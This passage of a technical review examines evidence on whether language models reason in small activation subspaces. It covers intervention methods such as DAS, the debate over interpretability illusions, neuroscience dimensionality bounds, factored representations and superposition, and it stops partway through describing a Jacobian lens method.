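The evidence that models reason with these dimensions is weaker. When Yuan and Su replaced the ten coordinates with their values from the same concept in another format, 90–96% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 44–56% when they replaced the whole activation. They conclude that the subspace is causally sufficient, but replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. An edit that changes nothing would score highest on this measure, and everything outside the ten dimensions stays in place, so the experiment doesn't test whether those dimensions are enough on their own. In all five models, the reported overlap also lies above its own 95% confidence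 interval, which makes the exact figures doubtful. Removing the ten dimensions changed the models' predictions less than removing five dimensions that distinguish the formats. The task also requires little reasoning, because each text states its conclusion and the model has no question to answer.

### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models solve hard problems by writing a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of the information they need is in that text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) erased the chain just before the answer and found that open-weight models lost 52–82 percentage points of accuracy on mathematical benchmarks. When a model writes down a result, the result becomes input to the first layer, so the model can process it again with all its dimensions. Even if we keep only two dimensions per token at one layer, a chain of 5,000 tokens still leaves 10,000 numbers.

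No published study appears to have found a small subspace that passes both retention and ablation tests on hard mathematics, code or long chains of thought. Existing studies amplify a subspace, suppress single features, or only show that activations contain some information.

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, recorded activations for the same proofs in English and in symbols, then kept the 32 directions in which the two versions correlated best. While a model wrote its chain, they amplified the part of each activation inside this subspace:

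h → h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖

Here P projects onto the subspace, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and λ sets the strength. Amplifying the subspace raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points in five models on logic benchmarks that included a five-step version of PrOntoQA. Random directions gave no consistent gain. This shows that the subspace can influence multi-step reasoning, but not whether it is sufficient or necessary for it. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers, because Fang and colleagues counted any chain without an answer after 1,024 tokens as wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, chains that had led to wrong answers became about ten steps shorter.

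Accuracy can also improve for simpler reasons than better access to a reasoning subspace. Earlier work improved answers to non-English maths problems by removing language-specific directions from the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) obtained gains of similar size by changing only the prompt, switching the worked examples and the answer cue to English or Chinese.

Ablation results are also hard to interpret when a model writes long answers. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed single SAE features associated with reasoning, and the output became up to 454% longer and more repetitive. Any resulting loss of accuracy would tell us little about reasoning, because a model that repeats itself can't finish any long task. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) got models to reason step by step on school maths problems by activating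 one SAE feature. Normally, this feature is active mostly at the start of an answer, so it may start the reasoning without representing any of its content.

Other studies only read the activations. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), classifiers recognised the first step of a chain of reasoning with over 99% accuracy at every layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that classifiers that seem to detect a kind of reasoning may be detecting the task's format.

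### What a full test would require

A full test would have to restrict every token of the generated chain, since the model could otherwise reason in the unrestricted tokens. It would also have to separate reasoning from writing. Restricting models to the syllogism subspaces destroyed their ability to predict ordinary text, which didn't matter for a one-character answer but would make a written chain impossible. One solution is to train two subspaces of the same rank, one on solving problems and the other on copying out finished solutions. If only the first lets the model solve new problems, the difference can't be due to fluent mathematical writing. In the ablation test, removing the first subspace should stop the model from solving problems but leave it able to copy solutions and write coherently about other subjects.

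The restricted model would also have to write its own chain, because it may find the answer in one supplied from an intact run. In *Ceiling of a Task*, accuracy on shortened chains closely followed how often the remaining text already stated the answer. The test must use problems that the intact model usually solves, and some of them should require methods that didn't appear in training.

Kean and Boix-Adsera say future work on long reasoning chains could test whether successive steps reuse one subspace or need different ones. They give the compute required as one reason for leaving long chains to future work. One MVS run takes 25,600 prompts for a single layer and rank. With chains of 8,000 tokens, that is about 205 million tokens per run, before repeating the search at other layers and ranks.

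## Does a successful intervention show what the network itself does?

Most of the evidence so far comes from interventions. Researchers change an activation inside a subspace, and if the answer changes as they predicted, they conclude that the network uses that subspace for the task. But an intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. The answer may then change through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, and a one-dimensional subspace may seem to hold a variable that the network stores elsewhere or in more dimensions.

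### A patch that misses the signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden coordinates. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y therefore equals x.

- h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output ignores it.
- h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 for every input.
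- h₃ carries the signal.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along h₃. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with the direction is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

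This is the output for x = 5, although h₃ still holds the old value. The patch takes the difference along h₁ and writes half of it into h₂, and the weight of 2 restores it to full size. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this record to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. The block's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the block's output.

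They used DAS to find a direction in this block that they could patch between prompts with the first two names in opposite orders to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (the difference between the two names' logits). A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and above 100% it has usually reversed.

| Part patched (layer 8, last token) | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
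|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, yet replacing just one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS had created a variable in the MLP layer instead of finding one. They expect similar directions to exist in any MLP layer between two parts of a model that pass information through the residual stream. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and further experiments on the direction they found there supported its role in the task.

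The same mechanism may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts through layers that didn't seem to store them. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 change to the weights, so such a change could insert a new fact through a dormant direction.

### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a correct subspace may well have a disconnected part.

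Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the disconnected part of a direction and checking whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the coordinate that carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as projection onto a direction requires, the patch gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. Rescaling also removes the loss for (1, 1, 0)/√2, because this network has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and show a large loss without it, so neither version of the test distinguishes them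 in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP layer has up to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network has more than one correct description. If we use the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃, their contributions to the output are x, −x and x. The supposedly illusory direction then carries a copy of the input, just as h₃ does. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in this example depend on the choice of axes, but reply that an equivalent change of axes in a real model would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream.

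The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. A reduction of about 50% can mean very little, since lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would qualify. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with an effect this size could together reverse an answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that it may have overfitted.

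Part of the disagreement is about what an intervention should show. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is a real discovery about what a network can do when someone alters it. But a patch that sets h₂ to 2 is weak evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs, where h₂ is always 0. Unusual states are hard to avoid, though. Even patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), a combination that no input produces. A claim that a task depends on few dimensions is about ordinary inputs, so anyone testing it with an intervention needs a way to separate the network's own effect from anything the intervention adds.

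### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing an intervention's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. Replacing the whole activation requires no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there.

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a unit direction u moves the activation by (u·Δ)u, so it changes the output by (w·u)(u·Δ). If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular unit directions that span the space, then

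Δ = Σ (uᵢ·Δ)uᵢ

w·Δ = Σ (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·Δ)

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the total effect, and one part's effect can exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. In the three-coordinate network, the parts along the alternative axes contribute 4, −4 and 4, for a total change of 4.

A direction with a larger effect doesn't necessarily isolate the variable better. In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output has gradient w = (1, 1). The variable lies along (1, 0), and patching that direction changes the output by 1, the same as patching the whole activation. Patching the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.21, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, even though that coordinate is the same for both inputs. Patching the direction perpendicular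 to this halfway direction changes the output by −0.21.

If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

(1 + 1/cos θ)/2

This formula assumes that all the prompt pairs share one such w. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ just before the output on tasks with two possible answers and found a median of 79.7 degrees. At that angle, a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

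The usual DAS objective favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how large these effects are by patching the last layer's output at the last token. The prediction depends only on this activation, so replacing all of it has the same effect as replacing the entire input, which they call the total effect. On a task about the sentiment of film reviews, patching the DAS direction had 3.0 times the total effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 2.0 to 4.8 times across six small models. Patching the DAS direction also exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of a larger set of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

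They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same random directions to match the total effect instead of maximising the probability of the expected answer. The resulting effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3%, so most of the excess came from the objective rather than the network.

Testing on new data doesn't solve the problem. A direction can push every input too far in the same way, including inputs it wasn't trained on. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on new sentence templates for the two-name task, its effect still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models they counted.

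Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation at the same token and layer in 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole activation produced 0.09 times the total effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 0.86 times. Most of this difference arose because the DAS patch changed how strongly the last token attended to the verb. Freezing the attention weights reduced the effect of the DAS direction by 89%.

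They recommend three steps for reporting the effect of a learned subspace.

1. Measure the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. Inside the network, the place may work jointly with another part of the sentence, so also measure how much replacing it adds when that other part is replaced too. Use whichever of the two effects is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the network.
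3. If the whole activation has no reliable positive effect but the learned subspace does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case to see whether the effect depends on it.

By these steps, the 46.7% effect in GPT-2's MLP layer is not evidence that the network uses the layer, because replacing the whole layer had an effect of −8%. The residual-stream direction had 1.14 times the effect of replacing the whole activation (140.7/123.6), so most of its effect could come from what the network itself does. But the check measures only the size of an effect, so (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-coordinate network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

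### Why the search has to be linear

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if any invertible function can take the place of the rotation in DAS. They proved that it is then possible to align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under a few conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
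- Every layer gives each input a different activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. An unrestricted function can then compute any variable the researcher proposes from the activation and store it in chosen coordinates. After the researcher patches those coordinates, the function's inverse can return an activation that leads to the required answer. The intervention can therefore succeed because the function computes the variable, even if the network does not.

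The problem also appeared in practice when Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, again using the two-name task. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

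In a smaller network, certain variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third when the maps were linear. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were located.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map found from limited data will work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small. Still, a good alignment is weak evidence of what the network computes if the map could have done the computation itself.

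The claim that a task needs two dimensions is meaningful only if we limit the allowed maps, for instance to linear ones. An unrestricted map could pack any number of variables into a single dimension. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, which stores both numbers in one.

Linear maps can fail, as they did in the untrained models, so their success is more informative. But a linear search assumes that variables lie in flat subspaces, so it may miss or overcount a variable that lies along a curve. A more flexible method that scores better, like the nonlinear ones in the BlackboxNLP competition, may have found such a curve, or its higher score may come from the method's own computing power. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps for this reason. Its intervention also remains a projection, so the size of each edit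 can be compared with the changes that ordinary patches produce.

### Do these objections apply to ACE and MVS?

ACE and MVS are linear, so the result about unrestricted maps does not make them meaningless. Neither method trains a subspace to maximise its effect, and MVS penalises overshooting.

The dormant-direction problem can still affect retention and ablation tests. Suppose that the average input to the three-coordinate network is 0 and the current input is 4, so the activation is (4, 0, 4). Keeping only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 2, 0), and the output is still 4. Removing that direction gives (2, −2, 4), and the output is 0. The direction passes both tests even though it has no component along h₃.

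In this network, ACE would avoid the dormant coordinate because it returns only directions that are combinations of recorded activations. It would return (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which the activations vary. In a real model, activations probably vary a little along every direction, so this restriction only partly protects against dormant directions.

MVS has less protection because (1, 1, 0)/√2 and h₃ both reproduce the output exactly, so training doesn't favor either. Kean and Boix-Adsera start the search within the leading principal components, where activations vary most, but training can move the subspace away from them. They also apply the projection to the residual stream at every token, so no signal can bypass the subspace at that layer, as one could at GPT-2's MLP layer. This makes it more credible that the subspace carries the information needed for the answer, but not that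 the intact model reads the information from those directions.

Removing the syllogism subspaces reduced accuracy to chance, so there is no sign that the rest of the activation pushes towards the wrong answer. In Schiffman's experiments on verb agreement, by contrast, removing the axis left all six models worse than guessing, and keeping only the axis made them better than normal. We would expect this pattern if the axis alone had a larger effect than the whole activation because the rest of the activation opposed it. The distracting nouns may be the source of this opposition, but the geometry of the chosen direction can also produce it. Swapping whole activations between singular and plural prompts, then swapping only the axis, would show how much larger the axis's effect is.

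The two papers tested their subspaces in different ways.

| Control | ACE | MVS |
|---|---|---|
| New data | New sentence frames and 40 new names in the two-name task | New content, three unseen templates and nonsense words |
| Random subspaces of the same size | Failed both tests in Llama-3.1-8B | Not in the main experiments |
| Networks that cannot do the task | No core in modular-addition networks until they generalised | Not in the main experiments |
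| Other methods | PCA and the direction that the output weights read; only ACE's axis for verb agreement was both sufficient and necessary | Comparison with selected principal components left for future work |
| Other tasks | Verb axis also affected open-ended writing | Memory, facts, arithmetic and others, with a check on the answer labels |

The MVS experiments lack a random-subspace control, but this matters little because a random subspace with one or two of about 4,000 dimensions would almost certainly fail to support syllogisms. It would be more useful to test whether a similar search succeeds in an untrained network. Such a network has no syllogism skills for MVS to preserve, so the researchers would have to supply a target, for instance by training a subspace to reproduce the trained model's answers. If the subspace also reproduced those answers on new arguments, the low rank found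 in the trained model would be weaker evidence about what that model had learned.

### Controls for a claim of low-dimensional computation

No single test rules out all of these problems, so a claim that a network uses only a few dimensions for a task should pass the following controls.

- **Whole activation:** Replace the whole activation at the same place, and report the subspace's effect as a multiple of the result.
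- **Retention and ablation:** Run both tests on new wording and content, and report the rank needed for each.
- **Power of the search:** Try random subspaces of the same rank, then repeat the full search on an untrained network and with arbitrary labels.
- **Ordinary activations:** Measure how far the intervention moves activations from their usual range, both at that layer and in later ones.
- **Repeated searches:** Use different starting points and at least one other method. If several different subspaces pass, don't present one as the network's own, a problem that also affects steering vectors.
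- **Other tasks and formats:** Check that the subspace affects the intended task more than others and still works when the answer labels change.
- **Intermediate steps:** Predict how the intervention will change a later part of the network, such as the attention heads that read the variable, and test that prediction as well as the final answer.

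## Does the task or the network set the number of dimensions?

A subspace can pass all these controls and still be small only because the task is simple. Once a network has computed the answer to a yes-or-no question, one number is enough to represent it, so any network that answers correctly can have a low dimension count at some layer. We can learn about the network from a low count only if we know how many dimensions the task requires.

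### What a simple task allows

If the later layers depend only on which of m answers is right, each answer can have its own point in activation space, so m − 1 dimensions are always enough, as in Schiffman's three-dimensional cores for four symbols. The seven days of the week need at most six dimensions and may need only two, since seven points fit around a circle. In late layers, unrelated tasks can share a small subspace if they have the same two answers. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only a rank-2 syllogism subspace in Qwen3-8B, the model could again distinguish English words from nonsense words if this was done at layer 26 or later, and could recall words from a list if it was done at layer 30 or later.

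The limit applies only after the network has computed the answer. In the earlier task of judging whether two facts agree, we can write the output as the product h₁h₂ of two coordinates that are each +1 or −1. Its gradient is (h₂, h₁), which points along different lines for different inputs, so one direction is not enough. Schiffman notes that a single output number does not guarantee a one-dimensional core when nonlinear layers lie between the core and the output. A low number of dimensions is therefore more informative in the middle of a network than just before the output.

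### A bound from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this question earlier. They often record hundreds of neurons while an animal repeats a task and find that a handful of dimensions hold most of the variance. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) examines whether this low dimensionality comes from the brain or from the task. It argues that neural activity can change direction only so fast, so it can reach few new dimensions during a short, simple task.

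Their bound uses the parameters that vary during a task, such as time and the direction of a movement. If L is the range of a parameter and λ is roughly how far the parameter must change before the activity looks different, then

D ≤ min(M, C × L₁/λ₁ × L₂/λ₂ × …)

Here D is the participation ratio of the activity averaged over repeated trials, M is the number of recorded neurons, and C is a constant from the theory.

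In one experiment, a monkey reached towards targets in eight directions. Each reach lasted about 600 milliseconds, and neural activity took 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, a ratio of 4.76. The directions covered a full circle, or 6.28 radians, and activity stayed similar over 1.82 radians, a ratio of 3.45. With two parameters, C is 2/π, or 0.64, so the bound on the number of dimensions is 0.64 × 4.76 × 3.45, or about 10.5.

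| | Recorded neurons | Bound from the task | Measured dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The measured counts are far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the bound. Gao and colleagues conclude that recording all 500 million or so neurons in the motor cortex would still give fewer than 10.5 dimensions on this task, provided the other neurons respond as smoothly as the recorded ones. Their data support this, since discarding up to two thirds of the neurons barely changed the count, while analysing shorter stretches of each reach lowered it roughly in proportion to the length of the stretch.

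The task fixes the ranges, but the network determines how quickly activity changes, so the bound depends on both. If activity changed twice as fast over time, the bound for the same reaches would double. The number of dimensions can be well below the bound. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit whose activity changes quickly but stays in a few dimensions, because its connections amplify those and suppress the rest. We can conclude that the circuit itself limits the number of dimensions only when that number is far below both the bound and the number of neurons.

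### Richer inputs and larger counts

If simple tasks keep the number of dimensions low, varied inputs should raise it. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that natural images evoked high-dimensional activity in the visual cortex of awake mice. The variance along the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n, so it declined slowly, with no point after which the remaining components were negligible. Natural images have a similar statistical pattern, but the 1/n decline persisted after the researchers removed that pattern from the images.

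How high-dimensional this activity is depends on the measure. With 1,000 components whose variances follow 1/n exactly, the first 24 account for half of the total variance and the first 473 for 90%. The participation ratio, which Gao and colleagues used for the monkeys, is only 34. The variances may also fall faster than the 2019 study found. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) applied methods designed for noisy recordings and found that the variances of later components fall faster than 1/n, which makes the activity substantially lower-dimensional.

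Recordings from the motor cortex also show higher counts for richer behaviour. In *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, the count during natural flight was several times higher than in earlier experiments with constrained movements. But a task that looks simple can still produce a high count. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, monkeys pushed on a fixed handle to make a Pac-Man icon follow a line of dots. They controlled only the forward force, but activity in populations of about 1,000 motor cortex neurons was high-dimensional. During the same task, activity in the spinal cord neurons that drive the muscles was low-dimensional. So the count can depend heavily on where in the nervous system researchers measure it.

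Part of this reasoning applies to language models. If the prompts differ in only one or two respects, we should expect a low count, even before we consider the limit set by the number of prompts. But we can't carry over the numbers, because a text has no obvious equivalent of a reach angle, with a known range and a distance over which activity stays similar. The brain studies also count dimensions by variance, not with retention tests. They give us a reason to distrust low counts from narrow tasks, but we can't use them to predict how many dimensions a language model would use for a hard task.

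### Do networks prefer compact solutions?

A network with dimensions to spare could use more of them than its task requires. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers do this.

Two hidden switches might affect a text. A model might estimate from the text that the first is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. A joint representation stores the probability of every combination. If the switches are independent, these are 0.48 for both on, 0.32 for only the first, 0.12 for only the second and 0.08 for neither. The four numbers must add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation uses two dimensions because it stores only 0.8 and 0.6, from which the model can calculate the four joint probabilities by multiplication.

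The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Shai and colleagues generated training sequences from five hidden processes, each with a state described by three numbers that add up to 1.

- Joint: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions.
- Factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions.

At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 27 × 16 = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, such as 347, so the input did not show that each token had five parts.

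A four-layer transformer with d = 120 learned the factored form. Capturing 95% of the variance in its activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By this measure, a perfect factored representation would need 10 dimensions and a joint one would need 135. The five parts also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Results were similar for a network with d = 480, which had room for the whole joint representation. They were also similar for sequences in which some processes influenced others, as long as the parts stayed independent once the tokens were known.

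The way a transformer produces its output may be part of the explanation. When the parts are independent, the probability of a combined token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its log probability is the sum of theirs. Logits are log probabilities up to a constant, which means the network can score all 432 tokens by adding one score per part. Each part with k symbols needs k − 1 dimensions, making 12 in total. The final layer therefore gains little from a joint representation.

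For this reason, the runs where the parts were not independent are a better test of whether networks tend to form compact representations. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer then can't tell whether a given token is genuine, but a genuine token carries information about all five parts. This makes the estimates for the parts depend on one another, which a factored representation can't express. In the example with switches, suppose both are on or both are off, with equal probability. Storing 0.5 for each switch would wrongly give every combination a probability of 0.25.

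At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, although this made their predictions slightly less accurate than possible. With more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues interpret the early compression as a built-in preference for factoring. Training may also find the factored form first because it brings the largest improvement for the least change. In either case, how the networks learn determined the number of dimensions early in training, and the task increasingly determined it later.

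Like transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks came closer to the factored form than to the joint one, but their variance spread over more dimensions as the networks became wider. Training does not always favour the smallest solution, since weight decay enlarged the cores in Schiffman's modular addition networks. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay soon after a network has learned a task, while its solution is still compact enough to study. Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their networks had no pressure from it to make redundant copies.

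### Random weights and linear readouts

A network can work in few dimensions without trained attention or MLP blocks. In 2024, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas froze these blocks at their random starting weights and trained only the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. The transformers still learned modular addition, multi-digit addition, bracket matching and recall of paired items, and their activations were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces. Training had found embeddings that place the input in a part of the space where the random blocks already do something useful. So on tasks like these, a small subspace isn't evidence that training has specialised the blocks for the task.

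Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers forces information into stable linear subspaces. Attention heads copy information with fixed matrices, and another fixed matrix turns the final activation into scores. Suppose a later part of the network reads a feature as the dot product w · h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Any change to h perpendicular to w leaves the dot product the same. So the information this part reads must lie along w, whether the text mentions "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

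The proof is sound, but it covers only features that a fixed linear readout can recover in every context, and for those a fixed subspace follows almost by definition. It doesn't show that all the features a model uses are of this kind. MLP blocks and the calculation of attention weights are nonlinear, so they could use features that no fixed linear readout recovers. The theorem also sets no limit on how many linearly readable features a task needs, so it can explain why subspaces are stable but not why they are small.

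A linear readout encourages a network to represent information linearly, while a nonlinear readout allows other representations. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The network got about 95% of unseen problems right, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations got only about 20%, and the embeddings did not form the circle that earlier studies had found in modular arithmetic. The circle did appear with some random starting weights, and the linear classifier succeeded in those runs and no others. Nonlinear representations are presumably also possible in the middle of an ordinary transformer, wherever only an MLP block reads a piece of information.

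### Making the task richer

Researchers can separate the task's influence from the network's by keeping the network fixed and gradually making the task more complex. For example, a prompt could state n independent yes-or-no facts and then ask about any one of them. The network has to keep all n facts until the question arrives, and the rank required until then would depend on how it stores them.

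| Facts to keep | One dimension per fact | Separate dimensions for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |

If every combination of n facts can occur and a linear threshold reads each fact, any network needs at least n dimensions. For example, two thresholds divide a line into only three segments, but two facts have four combinations. A rank that rises in step with n would therefore reflect the task and a network that uses no more dimensions than it needs. A much faster rise would show that the code is joint or redundant. A slower rise would mean that the network reads the facts nonlinearly or relies on some combinations being rare.

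*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. It studies how four pretrained models represent timers that run at the same time, and increases the number of values a timer can take from 3 to 51. The rank is the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variance between the average activations for each timer value. The last two columns show how much worse a decoder became at recovering a timer's value after a subspace was removed.

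| Timer values | Highest possible rank | Mean rank found | Loss after removing the timer's own subspace | Loss after removing another timer's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 84.9% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.50 | 75.3% | 0.44% |
| 11 | 10 | 3.25 | 79.9% | 2.05% |
| 21 | 20 | 3.48 | 79.8% | 2.96% |
| 51 | 50 | 3.98 | 84.6% | 4.86% |

With 17 times as many values, the rank only a little more than doubled, so the number of values doesn't explain the low rank at the longer settings, where up to 50 dimensions were possible. The models seem to place the values along a gently curving path, with similar activations for neighbouring values. The separation between timers weakened slightly as the range grew. Removing another timer's subspace eventually did more damage than removing a random subspace of the same size, which reduced performance by 0.76% at 51 values.

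But a timer with 51 values is still a single quantity, so this experiment lengthens the task without adding independent parts. It also measures variance and decoding, not what the models need to answer correctly. A full version would vary the number of timers and use retention tests to find the smallest subspace that preserves the models' answers.

Other studies varied related properties of the input. Tang and colleagues changed the number of worked examples in the prompt and found that their subspace stayed between 60 and 70 dimensions. This is a useful control because extra examples of the same relation lengthen the prompt without making the task more complex. Lee and colleagues varied how freely the parts of a text combine. They found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is not the same as the rank a task requires, reflected this variation because of linguistic features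 the models had learned in training.

The variety of training tasks matters too. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer that has to infer a rule y = w · x from examples, with a different vector w for each task. If every w in training lies in the xy-plane or the xz-plane, the trained network can also handle vectors that combine all three axes, but it makes errors when w has a component along a fourth axis. In this model, the training tasks set the subspace in which the network can work. A low number of dimensions on a test task could therefore reflect what the network was trained on, so the experiment with n facts should use combinations of skills that the model already has. Otherwise the rank might stop rising simply because the model can no longer do the task.

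## Is reasoning confined to a subspace, or is it sparse?

Retention and ablation tests usually check whether one fixed set of directions works for every input to a task. In the earlier example of a model with 4,096 features and one active at a time, no small set would work for every input, even though each activation uses only one direction.

### Few at a time, or few in all

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 perpendicular features, and each input activates two features, chosen at random, with strength 1. A single activation lies in the plane of its two features, but there are 499,500 possible pairs. Over all inputs, the activations vary equally in 999 directions, so the effective rank is 999. (They don't vary in the last direction because the strengths always add up to 2.)

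No small subspace would pass a retention test here. Keeping 500 of the feature directions preserves both active features for only 25% of inputs, and keeping 100 does so for 1%. Removing 100 fixed directions leaves 81% of inputs unchanged. But if we choose the directions separately for each input, removing two erases the entire activation.

A model that knows many things probably resembles this example, because superposition works best when few features are active and their directions use the whole space. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so k features active at strength 1 disturb the reading of another feature by about √(k/d). With d = 4,096 and 25 active features, the disturbance is 0.08, which is small compared with a true reading of 1. With 1,000 active features it is 0.49. If all the model's features lay in 50 dimensions, even 25 active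 ones would cause a disturbance of 0.71. A narrow task can still need only a few dimensions, because its inputs activate only a few features.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. The paper compares part of a model's activity to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists link to conscious access, but its measurements don't depend on that comparison.

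Gurnee and colleagues used their Jacobian lens (J-lens) method to look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

1. Choose a layer and run the model on a prompt.
2. For each token, calculate how a tiny change in its activation at that layer would change the activations at the end of the network, both at that token and at all later ones. These rates of change form a d × d matrix, called a Jacobian.
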